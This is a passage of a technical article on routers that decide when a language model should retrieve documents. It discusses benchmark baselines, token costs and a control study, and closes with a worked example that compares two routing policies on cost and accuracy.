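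With DeepSeek-V3 writing the answers, the best router got 43.7% right. Choosing a method at random got 39.1%, the "best-fixed" baseline got 39.3%, and an oracle got 60.8%. But "best-fixed" here means the method that is most often the training label, and each question's label is the method whose correct answer is worded most like the reference. The best-fixed scores match those of ordinary vector search, which is not the most accurate method overall.

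| Collection | Best-fixed (vector search) | Always hybrid | Best router overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 26.4% | 38.6% | 35.6% |
| Novels | 48.8% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| Legal documents | 32.2% | 36.1% | 33.8% |
| Medical textbook | 61.1% | 64.7% | 61.7% |

Always using hybrid search beats the router on three of the four collections. If the collections are weighted as the benchmark's averages imply, hybrid search scores about 45.1% overall, 1.4 points above the best router. When Llama 3.1 8B writes the answers, hybrid search beats every router on all four.

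The routers' advantage is therefore that they use fewer tokens. On the Wikipedia collection, a router scored 35.0% with 7,500 tokens per question, while the hybrid scored 38.6% with 22,000. On legal documents, the figures were 33.0% with 58,600 tokens and 36.1% with 230,000. Some of the reduction probably comes from giving up on questions, because even the retrieval method that used the fewest tokens on the Wikipedia collection averaged 9,000, more than the router's 7,500.

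The routers' input also included measurements of each collection, such as how densely its facts are linked. Adding these to the question raised the share of right answers on Wikipedia from 26.4% to 35.8%. But the measurements are the same for every question about a collection, so they may only identify which of the four collections the question is about. The training and test questions covered the same four, so the benchmark does not show how well a router would work on a new collection.

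The benchmark's composition also explains a puzzling result for the lightweight routers that Bansal and Agarwal trained on it. Reasoning questions make up 52.9% of the benchmark, factual questions 30.0% and summarisation 17.1%. With the shares assigned this way, a perfect classifier would save 28.6% of tokens in their simulation, not 35.2%, so the 28.1% saving they found for their best router is plausible.

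### Do search results add anything to the question?

A router that uses search scores needs one more baseline, an otherwise identical router that sees only the question. Hard questions may produce unusual search scores and also benefit more from further retrieval. In that case, the scores will correlate with the benefit without improving on predictions made from the question's wording alone.

Li and colleagues ran this control in their September 2026 study of documents, audio and video. Both routers used the same kind of model, training and optional retrieval steps. On new queries, search information produced a tiny gain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.011. On development data the interval lay entirely above zero, so researchers who tested only on that data would have reported that search information helped.

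A separate analysis of audio questions shows why a router's correlation should be compared with that of a simpler router. The rank correlation between predicted and actual benefit of the extra step was 0.31 for the router with search information and 0.34 for the question-only router. Adding search information also lowered the routing score by 0.08. For video, the correlations were 0.49 with search information and 0.46 without it, and the routing scores were practically equal.

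A router also had little to gain from choosing when to run some of the optional steps. One step replaced whole document pages with small regions. It improved the answers to 4% of queries and worsened the answers to 7%, apparently because it removed useful context. A revised step kept the whole page but helped fewer than 5% of queries. It took 43 milliseconds after a stage that took 1,030, so skipping it every time would have saved only about 4% of the running time.

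The study used only one answering model. The researchers also did not find a setting in which search information clearly helps, so they did not show that their test can detect such a benefit. Other search features may do better, as empty result lists did in the Danish encyclopaedia.

### Two policies on 1,000 questions

This invented example applies these comparisons to two routers. A developer runs a model on 1,000 questions with and without documents. The model is right both times on 400, right only with documents on 200, right only without them on 100, and wrong both times on 300. A direct answer costs 1 unit, and a search plus an answer with documents costs 3.

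Policy A retrieves when the model's confidence in its direct answer is low. Policy B uses a small classifier that reads only the question and needs almost no compute.

| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Helped questions among them | Hurt questions among them | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Always retrieve | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 600 | 3,000 |
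| Random, 60% | 600 | 120 | 60 | 560 | 2,200 |
| Random, 70% | 700 | 140 | 70 | 570 | 3,100 with a direct answer first |
| A: confidence | 700 | 180 | 70 | 610 | 3,100 |
| B: question only | 600 | 165 | 40 | 625 | 2,200 |
| Oracle | 200 | 200 | 0 | 700 | 1,400 |

The number of right answers is 500, plus the number of helped questions that get documents, minus the number of hurt questions that get documents. For policy B, this is 500 + 165 − 40 = 625.

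Both routers are more accurate than the fixed policies and than random retrieval at the same rate. But A costs more than always retrieving, even though it skips 300 searches, because it first generates 1,000 direct answers. B costs 29% less than A and gets 15 more answers right, because it skips retrieval on 30 more questions where documents would have spoiled a correct answer and only 15 more where they would have corrected a wrong one. A cheaper policy that retrieves less is also more accurate whenever the extra searches it skips would have spoiled more answers than they corrected.

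B certainly costs less than A, but its higher accuracy may be due to chance. Suppose B correctly answers 45 questions that A gets wrong, and A correctly answers 30 that B gets wrong. McNemar's statistic is then (45 − 30)² / (45 + 30) = 3.0, which is below the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the developer needs to test more questions to be confident that B is more accurate.

The ranking can also change with the domain. Suppose that on 1,000 questions from another domain, the model again gets 500 right without documents, and retrieval again helps on 200 but now hurts on only 20. Suppose too that each router catches the same proportions of helped and hurt questions as before.

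| Policy | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve | 500 + 200 − 20 = 680 | 3,000 |
| A: confidence | 500 + 180 − 14 = 666 | 3,100 |
| B: question only | 500 + 165 − 8 = 657 | 2,200 |

Always retrieving is now the most accurate policy. A is less accurate than always retrieving and uses more units, so the developer can drop it. B uses 800 fewer units than always retrieving but gives 23 fewer right answers, so it is the better choice only if a right answer is worth less than about 35 units.
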